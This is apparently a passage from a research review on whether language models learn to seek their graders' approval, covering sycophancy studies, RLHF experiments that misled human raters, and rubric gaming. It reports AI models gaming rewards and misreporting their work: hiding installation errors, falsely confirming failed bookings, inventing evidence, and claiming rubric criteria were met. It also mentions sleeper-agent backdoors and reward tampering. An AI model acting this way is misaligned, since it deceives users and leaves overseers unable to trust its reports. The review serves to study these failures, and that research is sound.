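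Accurate outcome labels may not be enough to keep a model honest. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues generated answers with one prompt and trained the model on them with a different prompt. All of the training answers ended honestly, yet the model became more likely to cheat, even on problems drawn from the same distribution as the training set. The reasoning before the answers may explain why. In half of the reasoning traces, the model mentioned a test case. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it identified one of the test cases as incorrect. Training strengthens the reasoning along with the final answer, so it can strengthen attention to the tests without ever rewarding a cheat. The researchers switched the prompts to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would do the same.

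Developers can also change which motives earn full reward. Redwood Research points out that inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is permitted, can let a well-intentioned model score close to the maximum. In the invented example, if the prompt asked for a program that passes the tests even where they are wrong, the model that aims at the task would also score 100, without putting the grader ahead of the user.

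The behavioral selection model also covers only part of what shapes an AI's motives. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motives. The post also says that motives will probably change after release as AIs gain better memory and more ways to communicate with one another, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection doesn't explain.

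Researchers disagree about how far this selection has gone in current models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that everyday use doesn't fit a model that pursues reward unconditionally. Such a model would be less trustworthy than current ones and would waste enormous amounts of time and money on strategies that work in training but are obviously useless elsewhere. A reply objects that other users have had worse experiences. Both sides are relying on impressions. A model that tried to please its grader only on tasks like those in its training could give both impressions, depending on what people asked it to do.

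Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in grader-following over the course of OpenAI's o3 training, as the selection argument predicts. Other researchers looked at the late model's reasoning and called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", but a researcher who had studied it disagreed. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, that researcher wrote that the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is", and referred readers to Vivek Hebbar's *How training-gamers might function* (2025), which is about models that understand their training and deliberately aim for reward.

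## Whether sycophancy is one trait

Sycophancy is a convenient test of the approval hypothesis because it takes several forms. A model may endorse a false claim, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or praise poor work. If the model does all of these to win the approval of whoever is judging it, they should tend to rise and fall together and to change with the judge's preferences.

These two predictions can conflict. Suppose a teacher hates flattery but is bad at arithmetic. A model that seeks this teacher's approval will stop praising the teacher but keep agreeing with the wrong sums. So when a model shows one form of sycophancy without another, this is evidence against a single target only if the judge likes both forms equally.

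### Early tests on five assistants

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran four tests on five assistants: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2.

- **Feedback.** They asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, then asked again with a remark such as "I really like the argument". The comments became more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when the user disliked it, although the text was the same.
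- **Objections.** After the assistant answered a question, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the first.
- **Hints.** The user suggested a wrong answer and added that they were really not sure. This reduced accuracy by as much as 27%, in the case of Llama 2.
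- **Repeated errors.** The user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake, though they could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants were trained on human feedback and showed this kind of behaviour, which fits a common cause and separate habits equally well. Approval is hardly needed to explain the poem test, since a model may simply be continuing from a premise in the prompt.

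### What raters reward

Sharma's team then looked for the cause of sycophancy in the raters' choices. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a far larger reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

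Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, however, so counting agreement alone isn't enough to measure it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled each claim by whether it deserved agreement. Across three datasets of human choices, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer of a pair than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margins were often largest where the user deserved agreement.

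The datasets differed most where agreement would be sycophantic. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for agreement varied across the datasets, so the approval hypothesis predicts different amounts of sycophancy depending on whose choices a developer uses. The Meta researchers didn't train models on the three datasets to check this. They warn that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

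A reward model also introduces biases of its own. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one scored highest by the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The more answers they sampled, the less often the chosen answer followed a user's wrong hint or repeated a user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' errors more often and gave more biased feedback. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

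These results count against the idea that sycophancy is a single trait that reward increases. They count less against the approval hypothesis, because the reward model may have scored some forms of sycophancy highly and others poorly. In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also chose the correct reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so when they chose a reply that confirmed one, it had persuaded them of a wrong answer, not just flattered them.

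### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, trained with a changed grader, in a product with 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, and even endorsed one user's claim to be a prophet. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

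In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and that this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

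The checks before release had the same weakness as the new signal, because asking whether people like the answers will not reveal that a model has learned to please them. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' feedback.

Several forms of sycophancy increased together in this episode when grading shifted towards what users enjoy in the moment, as the approval hypothesis predicts, but the episode is weak evidence for that hypothesis. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the feedback buttons. Learned habits would produce the same outcome if users rewarded each of these behaviours. OpenAI also retrained the model, so the episode can't show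 whether the model would have adjusted to a new judge without retraining.

### Separate directions inside the model

Researchers can also ask whether the forms share machinery. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern that goes with a behaviour, researchers average the activations h over answers that show it and subtract the average over answers that don't:

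w = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent).

The result is a direction, w. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations h as the model runs (h + αw) should produce more of the behaviour, and subtracting it should produce less. Researchers call this steering.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built simple arithmetic and factual questions in which the user states an answer. The model's agreement counts as sycophantic if the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and as genuine if the user says 6. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. Separately, they added exaggerated praise of the user to some of the answers.

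In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering one behaviour also left the others mostly alone, as these averages across layers show, in percentage points:

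| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The split between the two kinds of agreement is more surprising than the separate direction for praise, because the model can use the same words for both kinds of agreement, while praise has its own vocabulary. To control for this, the researchers varied the wording and included lookalike phrases, but they had no natural benchmark for praise. On harder questions without the knowledge filter, steering was weaker but still selective.

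Giving in to a user on facts and giving in on opinions may be one behaviour in some models and two in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, generated conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. They trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's activations when it gave in on facts, then tested it on opinions, and also did the reverse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Google's Gemma 3 12B, but 0.91 on facts and 0.61 on opinions in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering directions for the two behaviours were similar in Gemma (0.84) and roughly unrelated in Llama (−0.11).

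The difference affected how well steering worked in Llama. Steering with one combined direction cut the rate of caving in on opinions to 14% before the answers degraded too far, while two separate directions cut it to 7%. On facts, the gap was smaller, with rates of 11% for the combined direction and 9% for the separate ones.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive. They gave Gemma 2 the same 948 social situations with instructions to act neutrally or out of warmth, desire for approval, or fear of conflict. From layer 14 on, a classifier using the model's activations told these conditions apart perfectly, while GPT-4o mini, which saw only the answers, identified the right one 57.8% of the time. But all three motives shared a dominant direction in the activations, and removing the directions specific to each motive changed the model's output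 by less than 7%.

The classifier might have detected only which instruction the model had read. When the researchers removed the instructions and relied on the situation to create the pressure, a new classifier was still 96.7% accurate, but the situations also differed from motive to motive. The experiment shows that Gemma can represent approval-seeking separately from conflict avoidance, but not which of them, if either, causes sycophancy in ordinary use.

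Separate representations matter in practice because a developer who trains away agreement with false claims may be left with a model that still flatters. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that most such praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which a model can do without changing its position on anything. Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" with a single direction, but Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each of the separate directions, so it can shift several behaviors at once.

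But forms of sycophancy with separate representations could still share an aim. An employee who wants a good review may praise the boss's speech and also agree with the boss's mistakes, and someone could break the employee of one habit without affecting the other. A model could likewise estimate what its grader wants and use that estimate in separate processes for agreeing and praising. Steering either process would leave the estimate intact. To find a common source, researchers would have to locate the estimate, alter it, and see whether every form of sycophancy changed accordingly. None of these experiments did that.

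A shared representation wouldn't settle the question either. Gemma 3 uses the same direction for facts and opinions, but that direction might encode "the user has objected, so give way", a habit that doesn't involve seeking approval.

### Answers that follow a described judge

The remaining prediction is that sycophancy varies with the judge's preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in training by having a language model grade answers with written rubrics. They picked 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote one rubric that emphasised each value and one that emphasised its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that validate the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases under the rubrics that emphasised these values and 36.93% under the opposite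 ones. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, but the gap is modest, and randomly chosen values also moved sycophancy, some up and some down.

They also changed who appeared to be judging the models, without any training. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 6.97 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% with users who seemed open to it.

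That looks like a model telling each person what they want to hear. But a profile that fits a claim may also make the claim more believable, and even long conversations with someone else raised agreement by a couple of points. Those conversations should have little effect on a model that is inferring its current judge's preferences.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, suggest a simpler explanation, that models fail to ignore irrelevant cues. One of their sample prompts attributes the wrong answer to a maths expert, whose approval isn't at stake. When they replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on prompts containing a cue with its activations on the same prompts without the cue, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. They then trained models to respond alike with and without the cue, which reduced sycophancy in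 several Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results don't count against approval-seeking, though, because a model could also use the user's opinion to work out which answer would please them.

An experiment that describes the judge and leaves the user's opinion alone gets closer to the question. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to check a one-digit addition, and the model must reply that the user is correct or incorrect. Half of the users' answers are wrong. Each training prompt opens with a label giving the evaluator's "suggestibility level" as a percentage, and the reward depends on a number s that rises with it:

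| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user's sum is right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| The user's sum is wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ran from 0.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to labels from 33% to 100%. Correcting a wrong sum gets more reward than accepting it when the label is 50% (s = 0.75), but less when the label is 100% (s = 1.5). The two rewards are equal at a label of about 67%. Harris and colleagues kept labels below 33% out of training, then tested the model with a label of 0%, which means the evaluator can't be swayed at all.

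With that label, the model accepted a wrong sum in 21.6% of cases, averaged over nine training runs, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4% for the other two. Before training, the model accepted a wrong sum in 47.4% of cases and was 52.6% accurate. Those two figures add up to 100%, so the wrong acceptances are apparently a share of all sums, and the untrained model was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The model trained with correct labels also accepted more wrong sums as the label described a more suggestible evaluator, while the other two were about equally sycophantic at every label.

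The averages don't show that six of the nine runs learned to use the label and three stayed as sycophantic as the original model. The comparison also somewhat favors the method. Because s averages 1 in training, a model without a reliable label earned as much on average for accepting a wrong sum as for correcting it, so the reward gave it no incentive to change.

The experiment shows that reward can teach a model to answer the same user differently about the same wrong sum, depending on who is said to be judging. This is the behaviour the approval hypothesis describes. But the training rewarded the model for following the label, so the result can't show whether ordinary training produces the same dependence. Experiments that plant beliefs about reward models address that question more directly, because they change what the model thinks the grader likes without rewarding it for acting on the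 belief.

The model also doesn't need to understand what an evaluator is. The rule "correct the user when the number is low" would earn full reward and carry over to a label of 0%. The shuffled labels rule out an effect from extra text in the prompt alone, but they don't rule out the model learning this rule. A control that replaced "suggestibility" with a meaningless word would help show whether the description mattered.

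Harris and colleagues raise a different worry, that a model may treat a label as a clue to how its developers really evaluate it and discount a description that seems implausible. If so, describing a better grader would help least with the models that track their real graders most closely.

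## Convincing raters instead of being right

Even a rater who ignores flattery and cares only about accuracy can reward a wrong answer, because checking takes time, skill and access to the evidence. When a rater lacks any of these, the score depends on how right the answer looks. A model can then score well without being right, for example by inventing a supporting quotation, writing code that breaks only on inputs nobody tries, or leaving out a failed step when it reports its work.

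A model could convince raters of wrong answers in order to get a good verdict, or only because raters kept rewarding convincing mistakes. Showing that training makes models more persuasive is therefore not enough to support the approval hypothesis.

### What a rater can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters see only part of what happened. The model in training sees everything. The rater sees an observation, forms a belief about the rest, and scores accordingly. If e is the actual course of events and o(e) is what the rater saw of it, the rater values it at

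V_obs(e) = Σ B(e′ | o(e)) · V(e′),

where V is the true value of a course of events and B is the probability that the rater gives to each possibility e′. Ordinary training treats these scores as if they were V, and so favours whatever behaviour makes V_obs highest on average.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics software and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can switch off error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same blank log as no attempt. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, the outcomes have the invented values below, and the rater thinks a blank log hides a failure 20% of the time.

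| Course of events | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Installation fails, errors on | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, errors off | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
| Assistant doesn't try | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

Installing with error messages on is worth 1 on average, and the rater also values it at 1. Installing with error messages off is worth only 0.5, but the rater values it at 2.5, so training on this rater's scores teaches the assistant to hide errors. Leaving the messages on would score better only if the rater suspected a failure behind more than 80% of blank logs. Lang and colleagues simulated a version of this case, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

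They also prove a more general result. Let E⁺ be the amount by which a rater overestimates a course of events and E⁻ the amount by which a rater underestimates it, with each set to zero when it doesn't apply. Then

V_obs − V = E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose no behaviour both scores best and is truly the best. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-scoring one then raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the gap between them grows. This requires raters to overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

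Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the other failure overjustification, which means sacrificing real value to make good work visible. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The proof, like the definition of specification gaming, doesn't depend on motive, so hiding the error message counts as deceptive inflation even if the assistant just kept a setting that had been rewarded before.

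Developers could in principle correct for the rater's blind spots. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases by giving the training procedure the rater's exact beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three of them, one by what they considered luck, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth case, the feedback wasn't enough to determine the best behaviour, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages.

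### Timed raters and wrong answers

When answers are simply right or wrong, the rater overestimates by accepting wrong answers and underestimates by rejecting right ones. So, as shares of all answers,

approved − correct = (wrong but accepted) − (right but rejected).

If training raises approval without raising accuracy, raters must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

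The first task used a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The second task was to write Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. The problems came with an average of 34 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

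None of the graders used in training was that thorough. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in their pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This grader agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

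The researchers then recruited people to judge the models before and after this training, on 250 questions per task. For reading, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

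Accuracy barely changed with training, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Task and training grader | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

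In the first row, raters choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than if they had guessed. The formula above gives a rough breakdown of the extra errors. If accuracy had stayed exactly flat, almost all the new errors in programming would be wrong programs that raters accepted. With the task-specific reward model, about 11 of the 15.6 extra points would come from accepting wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting right ones. Those raters made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that training also made the arguments harder to judge.

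The raters put in at least as much effort as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the raters' comments. Before training, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers, in one case starting with a defense of option A and ending with a defense of option B. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It supported one wrong answer about academic journals with made-up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more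 tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

As a control, the researchers trained models on the true answers. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed graders. On the reading task, the reward had depended only on the choice of answer, so raters often found these models' arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

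### The probe that found nothing

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from inside the model. They started from a probe that researchers at Anthropic had built for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Like the classifiers used to study sycophancy, the probe uses a model's activations. It scores each program along the direction that separates text in which an assistant denies being a helpful AI from text in which it confirms it. On the sleeper agents, the probe separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 on a scale where 50 is chance.

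Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network and searched for its best settings. On their own trained model, the network was not much better than guessing. They conclude that methods that detect planted deception may fail on deception that emerges in training.

The probe's failure may also be evidence about the model. A probe built from the contrast between a helpful and an unhelpful assistant can only find wrong programs if the model internally represents them as bad behaviour. A model that aimed to fool its raters might represent them that way, but the probe would have nothing to detect in a model that had learned to write dense code that passes simple tests, with no representation of which programs were wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the model could tell its wrong programs from its right ones, so the result fits either explanation.

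### The stories that were cut short

Other researchers soon questioned how much of this result came from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that both the task-specific reward model and the Chatbot Arena reward model scored arguments in the reading task without the story. The task-specific model received only the question, the two options and the argument, even during its own training. Both models could therefore reward an argument for sounding good, but they had no story to check the answer against.

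The model in training was missing most of the story too, because the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still held enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not. In most cases, then, the model in training could only guess an answer and argue for it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models each chose a single option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

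They then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. This time they gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered and told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose to about 70%, against about 50% in the original experiment.

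To check that the full story was responsible, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy fell back to about chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in what the model learned. In the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but this pattern did not reappear. That decline may therefore have depended on the older model or the original prompts. They lacked the computing budget to find out which.

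Wen and colleagues wrote a reply, which their critics published with the criticism. They said they had deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate supervisors who can't check everything, such as a person with too little time to verify each argument against a long text. They added that common training software shortens long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. In their view, the deception was unintended because nobody had told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and because a flawed reward model differs enough from a human rater. They conceded that intention is a spectrum and that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

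This reply is right that raters skip the source text, and Lang and colleagues' analysis covers exactly that situation. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention the missing text. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as their precedent, people who judged without the story had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that checked quotations. The fact that raters can't see the story also doesn't explain why the model should be unable to read it. Developers who want accurate answers would try to make sure the model can.

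The human results for the reading task still describe what those raters did. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their higher accuracy doesn't predict its result, because a model that is right 70% of the time could still argue more persuasively when it is wrong. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that standard training on human preferences has this effect. It shows that a model learns to argue better when it can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise it.

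The programming result seems more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the model saw the rest in full, and the grader ran real tests. However, programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code and could be an innocent explanation for the unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the programming experiment.

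### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had already published an experiment on this risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

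One of their settings resembles the installation example. A user asks the assistant to make a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had happened, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

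Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the screening model was worse at catching. Ordinary selection would produce this shift even if the model wasn't trying to work around the screening to reach a goal. The researchers trained a new version under the changed rules, and once false confirmations stop earning reward, the next most successful behaviour replaces them.

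In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The trained model encouraged the gameable users and gave sound advice to nearly everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored no worse than the original model.

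As with the suggestibility labels, this behaviour could come from a model that aims for its judge's approval or from one that follows a simple rule earning the same reward, such as "encourage people described as dependent". Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, and note that users can install one unintentionally through their ratings.

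They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so the model can fit its tricks to each person. This makes user feedback easier to game, so an experiment on user feedback can overstate how much a model would learn to game paid raters.

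The researchers also let one of the therapy models write private reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done in training. If the model were deliberately pursuing good ratings, this reasoning might show it. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. It rarely included openly harmful motives. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the lack of talk about ratings is only weak evidence against the approval hypothesis.

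All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough to produce the behaviour. They found similar behaviour in several of Google's Gemma 2 models, so it isn't limited to one system.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A language model that stands in for a human rater can be just as easy to convince. Developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about the pH of water, a rubric might give 10 points for stating that the pH changes with temperature. The score is

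R = Σ w_j g_j / (sum of the positive w_j),

where w_j is the weight of criterion j and g_j is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared ways of preparing a model for this kind of training. Their baseline model first imitated answers written by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the baseline model, which never saw the rubric, for high scores from the grader, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

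On science questions, this model increasingly stated that its answers met the criteria instead of meeting them. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this a perfect score. A model prepared with the researchers' own method gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

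After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, this time with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. With the other method, the search flagged 1.7% of answers, and the average fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

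These answers seem to fit the approval hypothesis well, because they look like direct appeals to a grader and mention "the rubric criteria" although nobody had shown the model a rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest a simpler origin. The smaller model may have copied claims of compliance, along with real content, from the larger model's answers, and the reward then strengthened the claims because the grader counted them as evidence.

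Two comparisons support this explanation. The models prepared by imitation and by the researchers' own method were trained with the same gullible grader, but only the imitation model filled its answers with such claims. When the researchers told the larger model to write complete answers, without asking for a high score, the next baseline learned a different trick, which was to write outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and give a clear final answer, and received full marks. In each run, the trick seems to have depended on what the model had learned to write before reinforcement learning.

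A model that pursued its grader's approval might have looked for the easiest convincing answer however it had been prepared. But the other method may have left its model with few unsupported claims for the reward to strengthen. That model also scored higher in the end, so it may have had little need for such claims.

### Persuasion that pays and persuasion as an aim

In all these experiments, training rewarded the persuasive behaviour itself, so each model could have learned it case by case. It would be more plausible that a model was aiming to persuade if its behaviour adapted to a judge that was not part of training. Wen and colleagues' programming model comes closest to this. Its reward came from two tests in the benchmark, but its wrong programs also passed tests that human raters wrote later. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test.

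Predicting which inputs raters will test would require some representation of the rater. But the researchers had chosen the two simplest tests because people write simple tests, so a model could pass the raters' tests without predicting anything if it learned to handle easy inputs and neglect hard ones. Distinguishing the two explanations would take a group of raters with unusual habits, such as testing only very large inputs. If the model knew about these raters, it would handle large inputs first if it was tracking them, but would keep perfecting small ones if it had only learned to favor easy inputs.

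The reading task would allow a similar test if the model could read the whole story. Researchers could tell a trained model that its next rater has unlimited time and checks every quotation, then see whether it stops inventing quotations. If it did, they would still have to rule out that it was only following an implied instruction to quote accurately. If it kept inventing quotations that the rater was sure to catch, habit would be the better explanation. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues varied what the model believed about its rater.

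## Whether small exploits lead to larger ones

In the experiments on persuasion, training rewarded the same behaviour that researchers later measured. The approval hypothesis makes the bolder prediction that reward for one exploit will make a model more likely to use a different one. Researchers call this spread to untrained behaviour "transfer" or "generalisation". If reward for flattery teaches a model to seek a favourable verdict from its grader, the model should also exploit a faulty test, even if its training contained none. If it learns only to flatter, its response to the test should not change.

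In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues studied whether flattery leads by steps to reward tampering. Wang and colleagues report that Denison's team trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and that success at the easier ones made the models more likely to exploit the scoring later, in some cases through reward tampering they had never practised. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that reinforcing some exploits can lead to worse ones. This account is second-hand and omits the study's controls, which matter a great deal in experiments of this kind.

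### Training on flattery, testing on something else

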